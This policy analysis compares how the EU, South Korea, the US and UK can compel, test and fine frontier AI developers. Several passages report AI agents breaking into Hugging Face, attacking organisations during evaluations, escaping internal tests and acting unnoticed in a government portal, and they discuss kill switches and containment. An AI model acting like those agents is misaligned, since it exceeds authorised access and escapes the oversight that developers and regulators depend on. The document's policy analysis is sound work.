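Voluntary access is less reliable than access required by law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI would need new legislation before it could compel companies to share models. But such a law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this one outside the United States, and the US government could have responded to a British demand with another export order. A legal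 duty would help more with models that companies want to sell in Britain, because the companies could tell Washington that they would lose the British market unless they submitted their models for testing.

A government could also set a legal minimum, such as a fixed number of days of access to a version without safeguards, and leave deeper access to voluntary agreements. Companies might then provide only the minimum. The EU's new powers should provide some evidence on this if the AI Office and UK AISI disclose what access each received to the same models.

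## Legal powers to compel, restrict and fine

Legal powers over AI developers range from asking a question to taking a model off the market. From weakest to strongest, a government may be able to:

1. request information, which the developer can refuse to give;
2. require information, with a penalty for silence or a false answer;
3. compel access to a model, so that testers can check the developer's answers for themselves;
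4. order a fix, such as a stronger safeguard;
5. restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it;
6. fine the developer.

The order is approximate. A large company may prefer a fine to losing a market, and without the threat of a penalty it could ignore a demand for information or access. Governments also do not always acquire these powers in that order. In 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two models even though it had no general power to make their developer submit them for testing.

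The table covers powers that apply to advanced AI models. Regulators can also act under more general laws, for example when a developer misuses personal data.

| Jurisdiction | Require information | Compel access to a model | Order a fix | Restrict or withdraw a model | Fine | Who holds the powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the EU AI Office |
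| South Korea | Yes, after a complaint or on suspicion of a violation | Not expressly | Yes | Can order a violation to stop | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Science ministry; the institute has none |
| China | Yes | Through security assessments of some public services | Yes | Can suspend a service | Under other laws | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
| US (federal) | No general power | No | No | Export controls can cut off foreign users | For breaking export controls | Commerce Department; the US center has none |
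| Japan | Can ask, without a penalty | No | Guidance only | No | No | Central government; the institute has none |
| UK | No | No | No | No | No | Nobody; UK AISI has none |

China's 2023 rules mainly govern the content that chatbots and similar services provide to the public, so they cover only some of the dangers that safety institutes test for.

### An enforcement case under the EU AI Act

Under *Article 88* of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. Developers of these models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, must also evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

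Suppose Larkmoor, a fictional American company, sells such a model in the EU, and outside researchers think the model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus.

The case could start with the scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. The Commission's official text of *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to.

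The Commission can also act without an alert. Under *Article 89*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that builds products on Larkmoor's model can file a complaint against Larkmoor. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that Larkmoor's engineers could use to report anonymously. Ordinary users have no equivalent, because the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties.

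The AI Office would probably talk to Larkmoor first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough. If the talks fail, the Commission can use *Article 91* to request the company's safety documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Larkmoor must reply. Its lawyers can answer for it, but the company stays responsible for what they write.

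The AI Office may not be able to tell from documents whether the model helps with the virus. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if it has too little information to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where member states are represented. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state during a test. The testers can have every level of access that Larkmoor gives its own employees. The Commission can also make Larkmoor switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the AI Office runs. UK AISI and the US center cannot count on any of this under their voluntary agreements.

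The rules on outside experts may narrow the choice of testers, because firms with experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working for developers. The Commission must consider whether an expert had contracts with Larkmoor or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months, and Larkmoor can object to the Commission's choice.

If the tests confirm the suspicion, the Commission can "request" measures under Article 93. These requests are in effect binding, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk, so it could not order a safer model without the AI Office's test results.

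The Act does not repeat this condition in its clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, although those measures are more drastic. The Commission would still have to consider them "necessary and appropriate". Larkmoor could try to avoid an order by offering commitments, such as a filter that blocks questions about the virus. The Commission can make such commitments binding before closing the matter.

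Withdrawing a model would be easy if it runs only on Larkmoor's own servers, but nearly impossible if people have already downloaded its weights.

In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Act provides only for the Commission to set detailed arrangements and safeguards, and its articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim measures like this one.

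Larkmoor also has procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the clause that gives model developers the same rights as companies under an older EU regulation on market surveillance. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting, unless the matter is too urgent.

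Larkmoor has stronger protections before a fine. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Larkmoor can see the documents that the findings mention, except for other parties' business secrets. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the rest under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose the fine. A formal step such as an information request restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

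Under this procedure, Larkmoor does not have to wait for a test before releasing a model. The Act does not require the Commission to approve a launch, and Article 92 does not guarantee the AI Office any minimum time with a model beforehand. Most of these powers probably do not apply to a developer that keeps a model out of the EU, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September.

### How large a fine could be

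Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that refuses to let the AI Office test its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €4 billion could therefore be fined up to €120 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

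The actual fine could be much lower. The Commission must find that Larkmoor acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider any commitments the company has made, including under a code of practice. If the Commission set the fine at 1% of turnover, Larkmoor would owe €40 million. The Court of Justice could then cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

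A later decision can also expose a fast-growing company to a larger fine. If Larkmoor's turnover tripled to €12 billion the next year, delaying the decision by a year would raise the maximum fine to €360 million. This assumes that the Commission uses turnover from the financial year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine equals only about eleven days of Larkmoor's worldwide sales. If releasing a model ahead of a competitor is worth more than that, the company might choose to pay rather than cooperate. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so it is unclear whether a continued refusal would cost more each day.

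If a fifth of Larkmoor's sales were in the EU, being shut out of that market for a year would cost it €800 million in revenue, almost seven times the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until it complied could do more damage than a fine.

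### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The EU had a legal right of access long before the Commission could enforce it. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy website soon after the Seoul summit, contrasted this right with the weaker position of other institutes. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the Digital Omnibus, a law then in preparation to postpone other parts of the AI Act, did not directly affect these powers, but reported doubts about whether the office had enough staff to use them.

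Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the first letters must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

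One set of requests asked about safety and security, including tests by independent outsiders and monitoring after release. The other asked about copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal dialogues. Borak and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) instead give "more than 30" as the total for all the requests, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer the safety questions.

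The letters' title, "Simple request for information", probably makes little difference to whether companies must answer them. Article 91 requires an answer to requests about models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to give one. Mondaq explains, however, that companies do not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model.

The AI Office also faced a more serious matter in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility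 of recalling models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report works poorly when developers do not notice incidents, and Virkkunen said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

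Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the European Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI to October, not November. Both dates may be right, since KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November.

Some press coverage described stronger action than the Commission said it had taken. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as an enforcement case, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described the office as investigating both companies. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to open formal proceedings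 that month or in January.

Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents got out during internal tests or evaluations. But KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case for applying the Act seems stronger for a model the company already sells in the EU than for one it has never released.

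Formal proceedings could also add to a political dispute. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the case would be against two of the best-known ones. But civil society groups have asked EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The only power the Commission has used against OpenAI and Anthropic so far is its power to obtain information. It has not compelled either company to provide access to a model, so nobody can yet compare compelled access with the access companies give UK AISI voluntarily.

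### South Korea: real orders, small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its enforcement powers to the science minister. The act's safety duties apply to systems trained with more computing power than a threshold the government sets by decree. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, be ready to respond to safety incidents, and report on this work to the ministry.

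Under Article 40 of the original act, the minister can demand documents or send officials to inspect a company's premises if the minister receives a complaint or finds or suspects a violation. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

The maximum fine is much smaller than the EU's. Article 43 caps it at 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or ignoring the minister's order. Neglecting the safety duties is not itself grounds for a fine, so the ministry must first find the problem and order the company to correct it. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027.

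A $20,000 fine would barely affect a large developer. The developer would have more reason to obey the order if defying the ministry could damage its reputation or its other business in the country.

South Korea's institute cannot issue such orders. It contributes evaluation criteria and methods, which the ministry could use to judge whether a developer's account of its risks is sound. Article 40 covers documents and inspections but does not expressly mention model testing, so the ministry might have no clear power to make an unwilling developer let the institute run its own tests.

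### The United States: export controls on Mythos and Fable

The US government used export controls, rather than an AI safety law, to restrict two frontier models in 2026. Lutnick's order of 12 June suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. They determine who may receive a product but do not normally require the seller to make it safer. They can also affect people inside the United States, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block everyone, which could explain Transformer's report that a model went "offline".

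According to Transformer, Chris Fall, then the US center's director, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and the center seems to have tested the model only days before the model went offline. But these evaluations apparently had little influence on what the government did.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president. They included David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles then pressed his department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while a National Economic Council official pushed for more industry-friendly demands.

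This account comes from one outlet, which relied partly on Politico's reporting. The center's influence is also hard to observe from outside, since officials may have read its results and given more weight to something else. But the center certainly had no legal role. No rule required the department to have the models tested first or to explain how the results supported its order.

Tests would have played a larger role under the EU procedure. The Commission would need an evaluation that raised serious concern before it could order Anthropic to make a model safer, and it would have to be ready to defend the order in court. The difference is smaller for a ban on sales, because the Act does not expressly require an evaluation before a ban.

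A company also has fewer procedural rights under American export law. If the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law in this area, the government did not have to follow the usual requirements for public consultation on new rules, and the company could not use the usual route to challenge an agency's decision in court. The government could therefore act quickly, but outsiders had little chance to find out whether the danger justified the restriction.

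The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer, and the center again played only a peripheral role. No general law requires government approval for a new model, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may still wait for approval, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

The US government previously had a narrower power over AI developers. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department was to collect the reports, so the institute did not hold this power even then. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

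The bills in Congress would not give the center the Commission's powers. The draft Great American AI Act would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor licensed by the center, but Transformer notes that the developers would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### Britain: a promised bill and a narrower plan

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said that a bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body with some independence from ministers. This is the closest any British plan has come so far to giving the institute a legal right to test models.

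The government then repeatedly delayed the bill. Its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

A single regulator could be a body other than UK AISI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed creating a separate AI Authority in his own bill. A separate regulator could still help the institute, for example by using a legal power to demand a model and asking UK AISI to test it.

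The government chose a narrower approach in October. It plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services and their suppliers, to address attacks that use AI and the loss of control over AI systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying the changes would include reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the means to review serious AI incidents.

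UK AISI will also work with the digital ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain AI agents that cause an incident. The announced plans give it this operational work but no authority to make developers provide access to a model, delay a release or pay a fine. This could change, since the government had not yet settled many details in October.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incidents". She also wanted companies to monitor their agents while they run, because reports have often come months after the event. OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal, for example, took months to come to light. Richard Wainwright of the identity software company Okta wanted lawmakers to consider including kill switches in the bill, so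 that people could stop an agent immediately.

If the bill required AI developers to report incidents, Britain would gain a new power to obtain information. The power would apply only after something had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, so UK AISI would still have to ask developers for any model it wanted to test before release.

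## Whether the tester should also be the enforcer

UK AISI can test a model but cannot make the developer fix a dangerous flaw it finds, whereas the EU AI Office can do both. American lawmakers have proposed another arrangement, in which developers hire private auditors licensed by a public body.

| Design | Who does the testing or auditing | Who can impose penalties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
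| Tester without powers | A public institute | Another body, or nobody | UK AISI, the US center, South Korea's institute |
| Combined tester and enforcer | A public regulator | The same regulator | EU AI Office |
| Licensed auditors | Private organisations | Courts and government officials | Great American AI Act draft, FRONTIER Act |

### The case for a tester without powers

To be fair to companies, a body that can fine them has to give them notices, deadlines and appeals. An institute with no rules to enforce avoids these procedures, and Araujo and colleagues saw this as one of the advantages of the first wave of institutes. Such an institute can tell a developer's engineers about a flaw the day it finds one, without first deciding whether the flaw breaks a rule. The British government has kept UK AISI separate from regulation since 2023. Supporters of this design also expect companies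 to be more open with testers who cannot punish them.

The best-known precedent is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in a 1974 law because it often has to criticise that department's rules. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone. It issues recommendations, and when one is addressed to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. By the board's count, recipients have accepted more than 80% of its recommendations.

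That rate shows that a body can have influence without enforcement powers, but it probably overstates how much. It counts a small change to a checklist the same as an expensive new safety system, and some recipients might have made the changes anyway. The board began recommending automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress did not require such a system on main lines until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020.

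The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The NTSB usually works after a crash, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants answers, while an institute that tests a model before release warns of harm that has not happened. The board can also compel evidence, which UK AISI and the US center cannot. It sends many of its recommendations to regulators that can turn them into rules. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a regulator for frontier models, so an institute's advice goes mainly to the developer or to ministers.

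### Whether enforcement powers make companies less candid

Aviation offers some evidence that people report problems more readily to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report unsafe events and promised to limit penalties. Many pilots did not trust the agency because it could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing them. It has since received well over a million reports.

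American law protects the NTSB's work in a similar way. Nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Manufacturers' engineers help with its investigations, but the companies' lawyers may not take part.

However, the way pilots report their own mistakes is only a rough guide to how AI companies behave. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and a promise of confidentiality removes most of that fear. An AI company also wants to keep its methods from competitors and its problems from customers, whether or not the tester can fine it. Companies still do not tell UK AISI how they train their models, although the institute has never had the power to punish them.

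Supporters of enforcement reply that penalties discourage companies from withholding information, but penalties do not always make companies honest. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The FAA could require costly pilot training for the new aircraft, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the software's importance. The case supports part of the candour argument, since a company has more reason to hide information from an agency that can impose large costs. It also counts against relying on goodwill, because a company that will deceive a regulator may also deceive an institute.

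There is still little evidence from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the European Commission's questions in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether the threat of fines made them disclose more or less than they would have to a body without enforcement powers.

The candour argument is most convincing for information that lawmakers would not think to require, such as an engineer's doubts about a safeguard. It is weaker for information a company would keep secret from anyone. A government could also promise not to base fines on volunteered information, while remaining free to act on urgent dangers.

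### Whether a tester without powers is ignored or captured

Transformer argues that testers without enforcement powers are ignored, noting that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the US center. Consistent with this view, the administration cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, apparently with little regard for the center's tests.

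UK AISI is a counterexample, because by Transformer's own account it is influential in its government without such powers. Critics can reply that this influence is easy to lose, as Britain found in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to delay British access to new models.

Enforcement powers would not guarantee that officials listen to technical staff either. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would not need that official's agreement.

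A tester may be captured by the companies it tests and come to serve them. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending developers. Some critics told ABC News they worried that the US center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but even regulators with a full set of powers can depend on industry for expertise or money.

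### The case for combining the roles, and two warnings

A body that both tests and enforces, such as the EU AI Office, can act on its own findings and then test whether the developer's fix works. Its testers also know what evidence an enforcement case will need if it goes to court. When separate bodies do the testing and enforcement, the regulator may doubt the tester's methods, or each may wait for the other to act.

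The US highway safety agency, which both tests cars and sets their standards, is an older example of this design. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends that regulators connect audit results to enforcement, although it does not analyse enforcement itself.

A new airliner cannot enter service until the FAA certifies its design, but American law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

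The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification but had too few people to check much of the work itself. Delegating checks to Boeing also had an advantage, because its engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees can face penalties.

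The comparison with AI is imperfect because airliners need a certificate and frontier models do not. AI developers do most of their own safety testing, though no one delegated it to them. Aircraft engineers have refined their test standards over decades, while many AI tests are only a few years old. If anything, this makes it harder for a small public office to judge a developer's work from its documents.

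**The FDA and industry fees.** In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers to decide on new drugs quickly. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

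Critics objected that the FDA now depended on the companies it reviewed. Fees have come to pay for roughly two-thirds of its drug programme, and the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry every five years. The evidence of harm is mixed. GAO found that safety withdrawals rose slightly, from 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the law to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. If they are right, the deadlines attached to the fees did more harm than the agency's reliance on industry money.

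Drug companies pay fees to the FDA because they cannot sell a drug without its approval. UK AISI and the US center do not approve products, so they would need a law to collect fees from developers, or would have to rely on gifts that developers could stop. A handful of developers would also pay most of an AI institute's fees, whereas many drug companies share the FDA's. Stein and colleagues recommend funding institutes from a mix of public money and industry fees. This would be safer if the law fixed the fees and did not let developers negotiate how quickly the institute must finish its tests.

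### Which work could go to private auditors

Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and accounting. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where potential harm was high, the risks were poorly understood, claims were hard to verify and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. Private auditors did more in fields such as radio equipment, where there are many products to check and the potential harm is lower.

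The researchers would therefore have public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks or need deep access to a model. A market of private auditors under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and check how a company manages risk and protects its systems. For example, an institute would test whether a model helps make a biological weapon, and a private firm could check whether the developer follows its own safety procedures.

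The study also estimated how many people a public body would need by adjusting staff numbers from other fields to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year. This gave 600 to 900 people based on the roughly 1,800 full-time auditing staff in aviation, 100 to 200 based on the 1,200 in medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the 40 people who work on nuclear cybersecurity. The range is so wide that it only roughly indicates that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of auditors, while the US center has fewer than 70 staff.

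The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether any of the nine systems worked well, so a common arrangement can still be a bad one. Its aviation data, for example, come from a system that had recently failed to catch the 737 MAX's problems.

### How the American licensing scheme would work

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the US center license "independent verification organizations". The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire one of these organizations. The verifier would have checked whether the developer followed its published safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Roll Call reports that verifiers would have done this twice a year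 and sent the results to the center. The center could also have charged fees to both verifiers and large developers.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July with three sponsors from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The revised bill puts the new under secretary in charge of licensing and splits the audits into two types. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate.

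Suppose a verifier finds that one of these very large developers has weak protection against biological misuse.

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. It must report at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
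4. The developer sends this opinion to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the report, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier concludes that the danger is imminent, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

A developer that refuses to hire a verifier or give it access could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't clearly require developers to carry out the recommendations. A developer could answer every report on time, reject the advice, and face no order unless a catastrophe was imminent. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

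### The argument over licensed auditors

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defends private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). State attorneys general could also enforce the rules, so the system would not depend entirely on the federal government. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write one testing method into a statute. It wants verifiers to compete on their methods and lose their licences if those methods fail. Even Fathom would like the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

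Competition could also have the opposite effect. The bill requires the developer to hire the verifier and does not provide for anyone else to choose it, so a developer could look for the most lenient licensed firm. Very few developers would meet the $10 billion threshold, so a verifier that lost one as a client could lose much of its income. The bill tries to limit this risk by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

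An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and sometimes checked by other inspectors. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI safety framework, so the effect may not be the same size for AI, but the auditors' incentives would be much the same. Congress could copy the random assignment and the central fund.

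Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Without this protection, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few firms might enter the market. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be immune even then. The threat of losing its licence would have to be a verifier's main incentive to be careful.

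The 737 MAX case is only partial evidence against the scheme, because the people who checked the aircraft were Boeing's own employees, whereas the verifiers would be outsiders. It is better evidence that an under secretary with a small staff could approve verifiers' plans without being able to tell whether their tests were any good. To judge the verifiers, the government would still need people who can test models themselves.

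### State bills and the White House accord

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill on frontier AI developers, shortly before the federal draft appeared. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, the bill differs from similar laws in California and New York mainly because it requires audits by independent third parties. The federal draft would have added licences and legal protection for the auditors.

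In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed letting the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. In an early version, developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. This would have rewarded developers for choosing certification, whereas the federal bills punish them for avoiding an audit. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it does little to ensure that auditors are competent, unlike a licence based on an examination of their methods.

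The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ABC News reports that President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" and that by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Under the accord, a company would face no legal penalty for hiring a weak auditor or ignoring a good one.

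## Independence, publication and accountability

A government can control an institute by deciding what it tests or by keeping its results from the public. Even an institute free of both kinds of control can make mistakes, so someone outside it has to be able to check its work.

| Institute | Who can direct it | Who can stop it publishing | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministers | Ministers | Committees of Parliament, the National Audit Office, the Information Commissioner |
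| US center | The president and the commerce secretary; since about April 2026, two White House officials as well | The same people | Congress and its auditors, the Commerce Department's inspector general, the courts in disputes over documents |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission | The European Parliament, the European Court of Auditors, the European Ombudsman, the EU courts |

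None of the three has a legal right to publish a finding against the wishes of the people above it.

### Who gives the orders

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so they work for ministers, who can change the institute's priorities, as they did in February 2025. The Civil Service Code requires staff to present evidence accurately, and a researcher told to misstate a result could complain to the Civil Service Commission. But the code would not entitle the researcher to publish the correct result.

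The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so no member state can order the AI Office to drop a case. But the office has no such protection from the commissioners, who may also be thinking about a trade dispute with the United States.

In the United States, the center formally reports to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST, who is also the center's acting director. In practice, the reporting line has become less clear. CNA relays a report that around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

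In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, as carried by ABC News, does not name the office, so this may be the same arrangement.

Informal reporting makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If Congress asks Lutnick about a decision, he can say it came from the White House, while the White House can point out that the center belongs to his department. The move could also affect which records the public can request, because the White House science office has to answer freedom of information requests but the president's closest staff do not.

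### The Super Intelligence Force

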